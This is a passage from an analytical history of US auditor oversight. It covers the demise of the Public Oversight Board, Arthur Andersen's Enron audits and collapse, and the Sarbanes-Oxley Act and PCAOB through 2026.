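| The Board oversees the setting of independence rules | It gained oversight of the Independence Standards Board, which closed in July 2001, but not of the AICPA's ethics committee |
| The Board approves appointments to the Auditing Standards Board and the Section's executive committee | It could comment on members, and its agreement was needed only for the chairs |
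| The Board oversees the pay and promotion of the AICPA staff who serve those two bodies | The AICPA refused |

Negotiations over the charter lasted from December 1999 to February 2001. For months the AICPA and the large firms opposed giving the Board a say in appointing the two chairs, though they conceded that it had in effect approved those appointments informally before. The Board told the GAO that the AICPA and one or more of the Big Five had suggested a budget cap. According to Turner, Levitt saw the cap as a way to get the firms to accept a charter at all. Bowsher did not support the cap.

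The cap was more than 50 percent above the Board's recurring costs and rose with inflation, and the Section and the AICPA could agree to raise it. But when the GAO also counted one-off projects such as special studies, the Board's budget for 2000 came within about $700,000 of the cap. The cap would therefore have had little effect on routine oversight. It was more likely to limit unusual investigations, the kind of work the Section had refused to fund in May 2000.

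In an April 2002 letter to the GAO, AICPA chairman James Castellano wrote that the AICPA had adopted most, if not substantively all, of the recommendations addressed to it. He wrote that the cap would not impede the Board, and that the charter barred the Section and the AICPA from withholding money once the Board had consulted them on its annual budget. He also saw no need for the Board to oversee the ethics committee's work on independence rules, because that committee had five public members and the SEC set the main rules for auditors of public companies.

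Castellano's case on the ethics committee is reasonable, although the SEC's chief accountant told the GAO that SEC staff might still look to the committee's rulings where the SEC had no rule. Castellano's claim that the AICPA had always supported "no strings" funding is much harder to accept. The GAO responded by pointing to the May 2000 funding cut-off, which his letter does not mention.

The GAO thought the reforms had improved the system but left its main problems in place. On 3 May 2002, GAO head David Walker wrote to the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee that self-regulation was "broken" and that the SEC's oversight had not been effective in fixing it.

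### How the Board ended

At a Board dinner on 4 December 2001, Barry Melancon, the AICPA's president, told Bowsher that the profession and the SEC were working on a new system for regulating accountants. Bowsher asked to have the Board included in the discussions, and Melancon assured him that it would be. The Board's representatives asked again at a meeting of the Section's executive committee on 4 January and received the same assurance.

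Harvey Pitt, by then the SEC's chairman, left Bowsher a voice message on 10 January. Bowsher called back twice, but they did not speak. On 17 January, a few hours before Pitt announced his plan at a press conference, Melancon phoned to say that the plan did not include the Board. Pitt was proposing a new private body, with a majority of public members, to monitor and discipline auditors. A PricewaterhouseCoopers spokesman later confirmed that the heads of the Big Five had been meeting Pitt privately since early December. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, said that the industry had designed its own regulation "in negotiations with its former lawyer".

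The Board's members voted on 20 January to disband by 31 March. Bowsher told the Senate that Pitt's plan had made the Board a "lame duck", and that continuing would have misled the public into thinking it could still oversee the profession. He compared the decision to an auditor resigning over a fundamental disagreement with a client. The AICPA objected that the public needed independent oversight until a new system was ready. The objection was fair, but the AICPA had just helped to design a system without the Board.

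Bowsher still gave 31 March as the closing date when he testified on 19 March, but on 2 April the members voted to keep the Board going until the end of the month. The GAO says the extension was only for administrative work and a more orderly handover, including a letter about who should track the Panel's recommendations. The Board closed on 1 May 2002. Its staff continued to oversee the profession in the meantime, under an agreement with the SEC Practice Section.

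## Arthur Andersen, Enron and the reasons auditors yielded to clients

When the Public Oversight Board closed on 1 May 2002, Arthur Andersen was days away from a criminal trial. Weak oversight helps explain why nobody outside the firm stopped Andersen, but not why a firm with about $10 billion a year in fees and a reputation built over nearly ninety years would risk both for one client.

Arthur Andersen's client Enron had grown from a gas pipeline operator into an energy trader. It was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001.

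### Chewco and the Raptors

Enron's accounts relied heavily on special purpose entities. Under the rules of the time, Enron could keep such an entity's debts off its balance sheet if an owner independent of Enron controlled the entity, invested at least 3 percent of the entity's assets and left that money at risk. In *Report of Investigation*, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) traced how Enron failed even this undemanding test. They reported to Enron's board, and Winokur had been a director while the deals went through, so only Powers and Troubh judged the directors' conduct.

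From 1993 to 1996 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, jointly controlled a $500 million investment partnership called JEDI. Because they shared control, Enron reported its share of JEDI's gains and losses but none of JEDI's debts. In November 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to cash out and join a larger partnership, so it had to find a new co-owner or take JEDI onto its books. Andrew Fastow, later Enron's chief financial officer, chose a subordinate, Michael Kopper, to run a new partnership called Chewco that would buy CalPERS's stake. Enron and Kopper could not find an outside investor to supply the 3 percent equity needed to keep Chewco off Enron's books, so Chewco borrowed nearly all the money. Enron left Chewco and JEDI off its balance sheet anyway.

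In 2001 Enron and Andersen reexamined the deal and concluded that it had never qualified. Enron then corrected its accounts back to 1997. A similar error involving another partnership, LJM1, accounts for $103 million of the lost profit in the corrections below.

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105m | $28m | $711m |
| 1998 | $703m | $133m | $561m |
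| 1999 | $893m | $248m | $685m |
| 2000 | $979m | $99m | $628m |

How much Andersen knew about Chewco is unclear. *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld vital information. In *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, published by Accountancy Age, the firm dismissed the Powers report as a "self-review" that shifted blame away from Enron's directors. But neither Andersen nor Kopper would discuss the deal's structure with Powers and his colleagues, who could not tell whether it resulted from carelessness or something worse.

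The Raptors are better evidence of an auditor giving way to a client. Enron owned stakes in other companies and reported them at market value, so its profits would fall if those stakes lost value. A company can hedge against such a loss by paying an outside party to bear it. In 2000 Enron created entities called Raptors to act as the outside party, and funded them mainly with its own shares or contracts for its shares. LJM2, a partnership that Fastow managed and partly owned, supplied the independent money.

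If one of Enron's investments lost $100 million, a Raptor owed Enron $100 million under the hedge. Enron recorded this as a gain, so its reported profit didn't change. But the Raptor's main means of paying was the Enron stock that Enron had given it. Enron was therefore insuring itself, and if its shares fell along with its investments, the Raptor could not pay.

The Raptors supplied $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax profit that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. Then both prices fell. By March 2001 two Raptors could not meet their obligations, and Enron faced a charge of more than $500 million. It avoided the charge partly by giving the Raptors contracts for another $800 million of its own stock.

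Andersen's audit team let Enron combine the Raptors in its accounts so that together they showed a positive return. Andersen's own experts called this a "black-and-white" violation of accounting principles, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001. In October it announced a $544 million charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. Most of the equity cut was to correct accounting errors.

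### What Andersen's partners knew

Andersen had doubts about Enron for years, as shown by internal papers that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quoted in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, briefed Enron's audit committee in February 1999. His notes list nine accounting practices, each with at least one "high" risk rating. At the bottom he wrote that Andersen was "on board with all of these" but that "many push limits".

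In 1999 and 2000 Andersen put Enron in its "Maximum" risk category, listing "Form over substance transactions" among its reasons. SEC staff had complained of the same practice at Penn Central thirty years earlier.

On 5 February 2001 fourteen senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest in running partnerships that traded with Enron, and the company's need for deals to reach its financial targets. Somebody described its mark-to-market profits as "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep Enron because Andersen seemed to have "the appropriate people and processes in place" to manage the risk. According to the Los Angeles Times, an Andersen partner told Enron's audit committee a week later that the firm had reviewed the company's disclosures and would sign off on the accounts.

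In March Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron audit. Enron had asked for this.

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The other work included internal auditing and advice on structures that Andersen then audited. Powers and colleagues found that Andersen billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals alone.

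Enron's directors later said that Andersen had hidden its worries from them. The Subcommittee rejected this excuse because Andersen had told the audit committee about high-risk accounting once or twice a year. But Andersen did not press for changes, and it gave Enron a clean opinion every year, which was all that investors saw. Robert Jaedicke, who had chaired the audit committee, told a senator that he had never known an auditor to admit being too close to management, and that auditors "would not last very long if they did that."

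### What Enron was worth to the firm and to the partner

Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) gives the standard argument for why a big audit firm should have resisted pressure from its clients. The first audit of a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn the business. Later audits cost less, and changing auditors would cost the company money, so the incumbent can charge more than its costs. Each client is therefore a source of future profit, which it can threaten to take away. But an auditor caught giving in to one client may lose the profits from all the others, so a firm with more clients has more to lose by giving in to any one of them.

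An auditor who cares only about money gives in to a client if *V* > *p* × *L*, where *V* is the future profit from keeping the client, *p* is the probability of exposure, and *L* is the auditor's loss if exposed. The break-even probability is therefore *V*/*L*, and the auditor gives in if exposure is less likely than that.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million a year. At a 20 percent profit margin, that was worth about $10 million in annual profit, or $100 million over ten years, ignoring interest. Andersen as a whole would earn about $20 billion over the same period. A hypothetical office with $200 million in annual fees would lose half its profits in a scandal. Its lead partner earns $1 million a year, $600,000 of which depends on Enron, and exposure would end his career.

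| Who decides | Gain from keeping Enron | Loss if exposed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, if a scandal costs it a tenth of its profits | $100m | $2bn | 5% |
| The firm, if a scandal destroys it | $100m | $20bn | 0.5% |
| The office | $100m | $200m | 50% |
| The lead partner | $6m | $10m | 60% |

If the chance of exposure is 20 percent, refusing the client is better for the firm, but giving in is better for the partner. Losing the client would take away most of his income, while most of the damage from a scandal would fall on partners elsewhere. Even if the firm collapses, he can lose only his own career. The exact figures matter less than this mismatch. If refusing would lose the client only half the time, every break-even probability of exposure halves, but the partner's remains far above the firm's.

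In January 2002, Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, defended the firm on television by saying that Enron was "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees", CFO magazine reported. He was right, but the people at Andersen who dealt with Enron every day had a much larger share of their income at stake.

Duncan's incentives can't fully explain why Andersen yielded, though. Fourteen senior partners chose to keep Enron as a client, and the firm removed Bass when Enron complained. In both decisions, somebody could have spoken for the interests of the whole firm. Either nobody did, or the people deciding thought exposure was very unlikely.

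A wider test also counts against assuming that partners usually gave in to clients just because they had an incentive to. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2001) measured how large each client was relative to the Big Five office that audited it. If dependence made offices lenient, the largest clients should have had the easiest audits. The study found no sign of this, and auditors were if anything stricter with large clients, perhaps because a large failure would do more damage.

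### Did consulting corrupt the audit?

In 2002, the most popular explanation for why auditors yielded to clients was consulting. The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* describes Andersen as more concerned with consulting profits than with its duties as an auditor. John Coffee, the Columbia law professor, gave a more careful version in an interview with Multinational Monitor (2002). He said it used to be irrational for an auditor to risk its reputation for a client that supplied less than 1 percent of its revenue. Consulting made the client worth much more, which increased the temptation to take that risk.

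Even with consulting included, Enron supplied only about half a percent of Andersen's revenue. Consulting roughly doubled the fees from Enron, which mattered a lot to a partner or an office but was not enough to change the incentives of the firm as a whole. The audit alone also brought in $25 million a year, which was already enough to fear losing.

From February 2001 companies had to disclose what they paid their auditors for non-audit services, which let researchers look beyond Enron. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) covered about 3,000 companies. The researchers estimated how much of each company's profit came from accounting adjustments that its business did not seem to explain. Companies that bought more non-audit services made larger adjustments of this kind and more often just met or narrowly beat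 analysts' forecasts.

In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted for company performance and found no link between nonaudit fees and adjustments that raised profits. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) used a test that didn't rely on estimated adjustments. They checked whether the auditors of more than 1,100 financially distressed companies had warned that the company might not survive. Clients hate such warnings, but auditors with large consulting fees were no less likely to give them.

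*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) used confidential fee data from the accounting firms to compare companies that had to correct their accounts with similar ones that did not. The study found no consistent link between corrections and fees for designing financial systems or doing internal audits, two of the services that most worried regulators. Companies that bought more tax advice had fewer corrections, while higher fees for one miscellaneous category of services were associated with more.

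Most of this evidence is against the idea that consulting generally lowered audit quality. It doesn't rule out that consulting did so in Andersen's case, because an average over thousands of companies is weak evidence about a rare disaster. Companies also choose how much consulting to buy, so well-run companies that buy a lot of tax advice could mask, in the average, the effect at reckless companies that buy other services. Still, the data only weakly supported the theory on which Congress soon barred auditors from selling most such services to their audit clients.

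### Weaker lawsuits and a rising market

Coffee thought that yielding to clients had also become less risky for auditors. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that investors could not use the main federal anti-fraud provision to sue someone who had merely aided a fraud, which is often the most they can allege against an auditor. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 required investors to set out much more evidence of fraud at the start of a case. It also limited many defendants' liability to their own share of the losses, as the Public Oversight Board had urged in 1993. The ruling and the Act both reduced *L* without changing *V*.

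The timing of corrections to company accounts fits the idea that weaker liability made auditors more lenient. In a talk that Knowledge at Wharton reported, Coffee pointed out that companies corrected their published accounts an average of 49 times a year from 1990 to 1997, and 156 times in 2000. But these counts record when companies admitted errors, and some of the increase may come from a stricter SEC. Auditors had also yielded to clients well before 1994, at Penn Central and in the savings and loan failures, so weaker liability could have made leniency more common but cannot have been its original cause.

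Executives' pay explains why clients pushed harder. Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, received more than $140 million in 2000, including $123 million from stock options. The company paid almost $750 million in cash bonuses for that year, when its net income was $975 million. Members of the board's compensation committee told Senate investigators they had not considered that large option grants might tempt executives to manipulate earnings. An executive with options can make a fortune from one more year of good figures, so he will work hard to get the auditor to accept them.

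The boom probably also made *p* look smaller, since investors ask few questions when their shares are rising. Auditors weren't the only ones who failed. Coffee noted that 16 of the 17 brokerage analysts who covered Enron still recommended buying it in October 2001. In *Understanding Enron*, Coffee called this "gatekeeper failure", where gatekeepers are the professionals who lend their reputations to a company's claims. The analysts had their own conflicts of interest, but an explanation that applies only to accounting firms is incomplete.

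### Honest mistakes in the client's favour

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argued that most bad audits come from unconscious bias, whereas the accounts above all assume that auditors knew they were giving in. The researchers asked students to value a fictional company, some as the buyer's auditor and others as the seller's, and gave them all the same information. The students also gave private estimates, which they had no reason to shade because they expected a reward for accuracy. The private estimates of the sellers' auditors were still 30 percent higher on average than those of the buyers' auditors.

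In a second experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous cases. They were 30 percent more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules if they imagined that the company had hired them. This imagined relationship was weaker than a real one, with no fees or friendships involved. But the experiment also left out lawsuits and bosses, which might make a working auditor more careful.

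Bias fits some of the Enron record very well. Duncan knew that other accountants might disagree with him but was still "on board". By 2001 Andersen's team was also judging structures that the firm had helped to design and had already approved, so a strict answer would have meant admitting past mistakes. Bias fits the removal of Bass less well, because someone at Andersen had to choose knowingly between an expert and a client.

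The explanations are compatible, but they point to different remedies. Larger penalties might deter an auditor who weighs the risks of yielding to a client, but they do little to deter one who sincerely believes the client is right. Preventing clients from choosing and paying their auditors should help in both cases.

### How Andersen fell

According to the Supreme Court's opinion, Andersen had set up a crisis team for Enron by early September 2001. On 9 October one of its lawyers, Nancy Temple, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". Andersen's policy barred employees from destroying related documents once someone had threatened a lawsuit, but it set out only notification procedures for an investigation that was merely likely. On 10 October a partner, Michael Odom, told 89 employees at a training meeting that if they destroyed papers in the normal course and a lawsuit came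 the next day, "that's great".

Temple then reminded Odom and others about the document policy, which also told staff to discard anything they did not need to support their work. On 19 October Enron sent Andersen the SEC's letter asking for information. On 23 October Duncan told the audit team to comply with the policy, and the team destroyed large quantities of paper and computer files. The shredding stopped on 9 November, when Duncan's secretary wrote "No more shredding", a day after the SEC served a subpoena.

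Andersen itself disclosed the destruction. In January 2002 James Greenwood, who chaired the House hearing published as *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002), said that investigators had found no employee who had objected, but they later found at least two. One partner told Duncan that it "wouldn't be the best time in the world" to be shredding. An investigator for the firm saw Duncan start to destroy a document with the words "smoking gun" on it, and warned him to keep such papers. Andersen fired Duncan, who later pleaded guilty to witness tampering.

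Prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen in March 2002. The jury deliberated for seven days, declared itself deadlocked, and returned a guilty verdict after three more. Andersen gave up auditing public companies at the end of August.

In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Andersen could be convicted only if it knew it was doing wrong, but the trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if the firm honestly believed its conduct was lawful. She had also removed the word "dishonestly" from the definition of the crime at the prosecutors' request. The Court did not find that Andersen was innocent. Prosecutors did not retry the case, since little of the firm remained.

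Arthur Andersen collapsed after it was indicted for and convicted of obstructing justice through its handling of Enron documents. It was not charged over the audits themselves.

### Reputation came too late

In DeAngelo's theory, fear of losing other clients restrains the auditor. Andersen did lose its other clients in 2002, so the theory was right about the size of the loss, but the timing fits the theory less well. Jan Barton's *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?* (2005) found that 95 percent of the clients in its sample did not switch until after the indictment. By then Enron had been bankrupt for three months and the shredding had been public for two. The clients that left sooner tended to have more press coverage and more analysts and large investors watching them.

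Researchers disagree about how much investors cared about Andersen's reputation. Chaney and Philipich's *Shredded Reputation* (2002) found that share prices of Andersen's other clients fell in the three days after the firm admitted shredding Enron documents, and fell more for clients of its Houston office. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) replied in *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal* that other news explained much of the fall, because Andersen had so many energy clients.

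Earlier scandals had done Andersen little visible harm. Montgomery, Heavner and colleagues (2002) counted at least 12 cases over 20 years in which Andersen had settled with the government or shareholders over its audits. Their report for a group of consumer organisations, *Who's Watching The Watchdogs?*, concluded that the firm treated settlements as a cost of doing business. In June 2001 Andersen paid the SEC $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, which was then a record fine for an accounting firm but about what Enron paid it in seven weeks.

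A partner at the February 2001 meeting who looked at this history would have seen a firm that got caught fairly often and always survived. He would have put *L* at some millions of dollars, or perhaps a few hundred million, which made keeping Enron as a client look sensible. Outsiders could not easily correct him, because most of the settlements included no admission of fault and the firm's last peer review was clean. Only a criminal charge made most clients leave. Their departure then hurt tens of thousands of employees, most of whom had never worked on Enron.

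## What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed, and how well it worked

When a jury convicted Arthur Andersen in June 2002, Congress had not yet decided who should oversee auditors. The SEC already had Harvey Pitt's plan for a privately funded disciplinary body. But under that plan the AICPA would have kept writing the auditing standards, and the Public Oversight Board complained that nobody outside the profession would have overseen that work.

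The Senate Banking Committee, under Paul Sarbanes, had spent February and March hearing the case for something stronger. Harold Williams, whose 1978 warnings had come true, testified that the Public Oversight Board was "beholden for its funding to the very people it is supposed to oversee". Charles Bowsher opposed having practising auditors on a new board, even as a minority. According to a PCAOB member's later account of the hearings, he doubted that the public members could keep control if auditors served with them.

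Sarbanes also worried that the private bodies that set accounting standards raised money by "going around with a tin cup" to the companies their rules affected. For example, according to an email from David Duncan, who ran the Enron audit, the body that set international standards had asked Enron for $500,000 over five years, and Enron's chief accounting officer wanted to know whether paying would give Enron access to the body's trustees.

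In February the AICPA said it would not oppose a ban on selling information technology and internal audit services to audit clients. But it lobbied against Sarbanes's bill and preferred a milder one, which the House had passed in April by 334 votes to 90.

### Would Enron have been enough?

On 18 June Sarbanes's committee approved his bill by 17 votes to 4. A week later WorldCom, a telecommunications company that Andersen had also audited, disclosed that it had inflated its earnings by about $3.8 billion, mostly by recording running costs as investments. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 on 15 July, the House approved the final version 423 to 3, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July.

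*Accounting's Big Lie*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), credits WorldCom with the Act's passage and says it was unclear that Congress would do anything after Enron alone. That probably goes a little too far, since the House and the Senate committee had both acted before WorldCom's disclosure. Enron alone might well have produced a law, but the two chambers would have had to agree on one text while the accountants lobbied for the weaker version and the public lost interest. Penn Central and the bribery scandals had led to a bill in 1978, but it never passed.

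### What each remedy was for

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB and required public companies to fund it through fees proportional to their market value. This was a response to an episode in May 2000, when the SEC Practice Section stopped a review by refusing to fund it. Accounting firms have no say over the fees. The same system funds the private body that sets accounting standards, so that body no longer has to ask for donations.

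Full-time PCAOB inspectors replaced the peer reviewers whom firms had hired from one another. The PCAOB member who described the hearings thought peer reviewers had been too ready to believe each fault they found was isolated. They had also failed to follow up on pay schemes that penalized auditors for being too tough on clients who might buy consulting. The inspectors work for the regulator, choose which audits to examine and may examine audits under litigation, so they could have read the Enron papers that Deloitte was not allowed to examine.

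The old disciplinary committees could not compel anyone to talk. Under the Act, a firm must register with the PCAOB to audit public companies, and it risks losing that registration if it withholds documents or testimony. The PCAOB can also fine firms and bar individuals, and it doesn't have to wait for lawsuits to end. Investors who sue an auditor cannot obtain the PCAOB's investigation files, which removes one of the firms' best excuses for not cooperating. The PCAOB also took over setting auditing standards from the profession, whose own rules Price Waterhouse had cited in its defense in 1940.

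Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, although there was little evidence that consulting had generally damaged audits. Auditors may still sell tax advice to these companies if the company's audit committee approves. That committee, made up of independent directors, must now appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. The SEC had wanted a similar arrangement since the McKesson & Robbins fraud.

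Much of this resembles the Independent Institute of Accountancy that the Public Oversight Board proposed in March 2002, but some of the differences turned out to matter.

| | Proposed Institute | Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
|---|---|---|
| Governing board | Seven members, two of them full-time; the heads of the SEC, Federal Reserve and Treasury choose the chair and then join the chair in choosing the rest | Five full-time members, appointed by the SEC |
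| Who can remove a member | Two thirds of the board itself | The SEC |
| Firms with more than 100 public clients | Institute staff review them every year | PCAOB staff inspect them every year |
| Smaller firms | Other accounting firms review them, chosen and paid by the Institute | PCAOB staff inspect them every three years |
| Findings about a firm's quality controls | Public | Secret if the firm fixes the fault within 12 months |
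| Changing auditors | A new firm every seven years, which the company normally cannot dismiss early | A new lead partner every five years; the firm can stay indefinitely |
| Auditors who join a client | Two-year wait | One-year wait |

The Act went further than the Board had asked by requiring independent inspections of small firms as well as large ones. But it set weaker limits on the auditor's relationship with the client than the Board had wanted.

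### The company still pays

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, so a client can still be worth decades of fees. John Biggs, a member of the Public Oversight Board, told the Senate that regular changes would be a "powerful antidote" to conflicts of interest. If a company couldn't fire its audit firm but had to replace it after seven years, the firm would have little to gain by pleasing the managers. The usual objection is that an auditor who knows the business does a better job.

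Audit committees are an improvement on managers as overseers of the auditor, but they also work for the audited company. POGO gives examples of how little the incentives changed inside the audit firms. In 2014, partners at PricewaterhouseCoopers gave an auditor who wanted a promotion this advice: "build the relationships where the client would never want to leave". Robert Conway, a former audit partner at a large firm, wrote in 2020 that a partner's job security depends mainly on their client list.

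In terms of the earlier calculation, the consulting ban somewhat reduced *V*, the profit at stake in a client. Otherwise, the Act mostly used inspections to raise *p*, the chance of exposure, and penalties to raise *L*, the loss from it. A regulator that relies on inspections and penalties has to keep them up every year, because the temptation remains.

POGO wants to address the temptation itself. Its options include having a regulator, stock exchange or insurer assign the auditor, and paying a second team a bounty for problems it finds. None of the five large audit firms POGO approached would say in what sense a company's auditor is independent.

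### Were the inspections better than peer review?

Lennox and Pittman collected 545 PCAOB inspection reports, covering the period to the end of 2007, and 1,982 peer review reports issued from 1997 onwards. Peer reviewers gave an unmodified opinion 96.8 percent of the time, while PCAOB inspectors reported at least one serious defect in 54 percent of their reports. Some of this difference arises because inspectors listed each serious defect in each audit they sampled, whereas peer reviewers reported only problems that occurred throughout a firm's work.

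The study also found that firms were more likely to switch reviewers after a modified or adverse peer review, an option they lost under the PCAOB.

Lennox and Pittman's main result went against the new system, because audit firms did not lose clients when PCAOB inspection reports contained more defects than a firm's size and past peer reviews predicted. Hilary and Lennox had shown that firms did lose clients after bad peer reviews. Clients had responded mainly to the peer reviewers' overall grade and to the faults they disclosed in firms' quality controls. PCAOB reports give no overall grade, and the Act keeps the quality control findings secret if the firm fixes the problems in time.

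So the public knew less about which audit firms were good than it had under self-regulation. Audits did not necessarily get worse, since a firm may fix its faults to keep them secret. This is the best argument for the secrecy rule. But the rule also protects a firm from losing the business that disclosure would have driven away. In *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, inspectors named public disclosure and the power to punish among the main reasons auditors respond to their criticism.

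*Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation* (Anantharaman, 2012) followed the same audit firms from peer review to PCAOB inspection. Firms that had chosen their own peer reviewers, or reviewers they probably knew, tended to get a kinder verdict from them than from the PCAOB later, which supports the suspicion of friendly reviews. However, peer reviewers who knew the firm's industry were less likely to be so generous, and those from the same area tended to be harsher than the PCAOB. Both groups seem to have understood the firms better.

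The PCAOB gave up some of this expertise to get inspectors with no stake in the result, though its inspectors still averaged 12 years in public accounting. The best peer reviewer, a local competitor who knew the business, may have been a better inspector than anyone the PCAOB could send, but firms under peer review were free to choose someone else.

Evidence on whether inspection and peer review findings reflected real audit quality is mixed. Gunny and Zhang (2007), in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that clients' earnings figures were less reliable where PCAOB inspectors had reported breaches of accounting rules, but found no significant link between peer review results and the reliability of earnings. However, Casterella, Jensen and Knechel, using records from a company that insured auditors, found that audit firms with bad peer reviews tended to have overworked staff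 and risky clients. PCAOB inspectors did catch some serious failures. Lennox and Pittman cite a count of 316 early reports on small audit firms, in which 22 inspections led a client to correct its published accounts.

Investors seem to have noticed the new regime, even if clients ignored individual reports. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2018), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, as they should if investors trusted the figures more. Clouse (2015), in *Public audit oversight may lower costs*, describes how this could benefit the companies themselves.

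Inspection drove almost half the small audit firms out of the American market, according to Löhlein. If the worst ones left, average quality may have risen, but there was less competition and companies had fewer auditors to choose from.

The early research provides the least evidence about the largest firms, which matter most. Only 22 of the inspection reports Lennox and Pittman studied covered firms with at least 100 public clients, and ten of those were on the Big Four, the largest firms after Andersen's collapse. Inspectors did at least look closely at these larger firms, where peer review had been weakest. They typically spent five months at each, compared with four days at a smaller firm.

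### Stealing the exam

In 2019 the SEC charged KPMG, one of the Big Four, over a scheme to cheat on PCAOB inspections, which the SEC compared to "stealing the exam". Senior people at the firm had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG or hoped to. The firm could then review those audits and tidy the paperwork before the inspectors saw it.

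KPMG partners had also sent one another answers to internal training tests, and some had asked their subordinates for them. KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million, and several accountants pleaded guilty to crimes or were convicted. The PCAOB later brought cases against two other firms for sharing answers to tests, some of them on professional independence. More than 1,100 people had taken part at KPMG's Australian affiliate, and more than 1,200 at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Canada.

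It is hard to argue from this that statutory oversight had made the firms honest. The leak also shows that a regulator can become dependent on an industry without taking its money, if its staff expect to work there next. Still, KPMG took a large risk to get those lists, which suggests that it feared the inspections more than firms had feared the peer reviews they commissioned themselves.

For years, inspectors have judged large percentages of the big firms' audits defective, according to POGO's *What the U.K. Can Learn from the U.S. Experience with Audit Reform*. In a defective audit, the auditor had no adequate basis for vouching for the accounts or the company's controls. High defect rates could mean that audits are bad, that inspectors are strict, or that inspectors pick the riskiest audits to look at. The rates do not measure how often the accounts themselves are wrong.

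### The fight over the PCAOB

That last point is central to the case against the PCAOB. A former member of its board, writing for the Cato Institute in 2026, argued that inspectors had been finding more deficiencies even though companies were correcting their accounts less often. On this view, the PCAOB was punishing auditors who had reached the right answer but were missing paperwork. From January 2022 to March 2025, about 27 percent of its enforcement orders concerned minor matters such as late forms.

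The criticism has some force, but those minor cases produced only 6 percent of the fines. Corrections to accounts are also an incomplete test of audit quality, because they include only errors that somebody found. An audit can be bad even when the accounts are right, as when an auditor never checks the inventory but it turns out to be there.

The former member also objected to the PCAOB's budget and to the power of its chair. The budget grew by 40 percent over four years, and in 2025 it exceeded that of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees the American derivatives market. In 2024 the PCAOB inspected 930 audits at 232 firms. Its chair ran both the board and the staff, and other members could not call a meeting. The former member wanted Congress to move the PCAOB's work into the SEC, where legislators would control the budget.

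In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* that board members' protection from removal was unconstitutional, because the SEC could dismiss them only for cause and the President could dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for cause. The Court struck out the board members' protection and let the PCAOB continue. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

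Moving inspections to the SEC would not restore self-regulation, and a government agency might do them well. The main risk is underfunding. The SEC left auditing to the auditors in the 1930s partly because it lacked resources, and the Act's fees were meant to prevent another shortage. The SEC has to approve the budget and has been cutting it over the past year, which is hard to reconcile with the former member's claim that these fees are "essentially unlimited."

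The PCAOB's budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, with pay cuts of 52 percent for the chair and 42 percent for the other board members (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025). In November 2026 the board approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). That is about an eighth less than in 2025, but still more than 65 times the $5.2 million cap on the Public Oversight Board's budget, without adjusting for inflation.

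The SEC has also replaced most of the board. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that such turnover is not new when an administration changes. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor who held several leadership posts at EY, another of the Big Four. His background supplies the expertise that critics said was missing, but it also raises the concern that led Bowsher to want auditors kept off the board.

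In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to drop several quality control rules it had adopted in 2024. One of them would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But enforcement has continued. In November it set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct, which *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) presents as a way to strengthen its investigations.

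The change most like the old system would have inspectors judge a firm's quality controls and, if those are sound, review fewer individual audits. The former board member wants this, and the PCAOB is moving the same way. One current member said in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* that inspections would focus more on quality control systems, and enforcement on significant violations.

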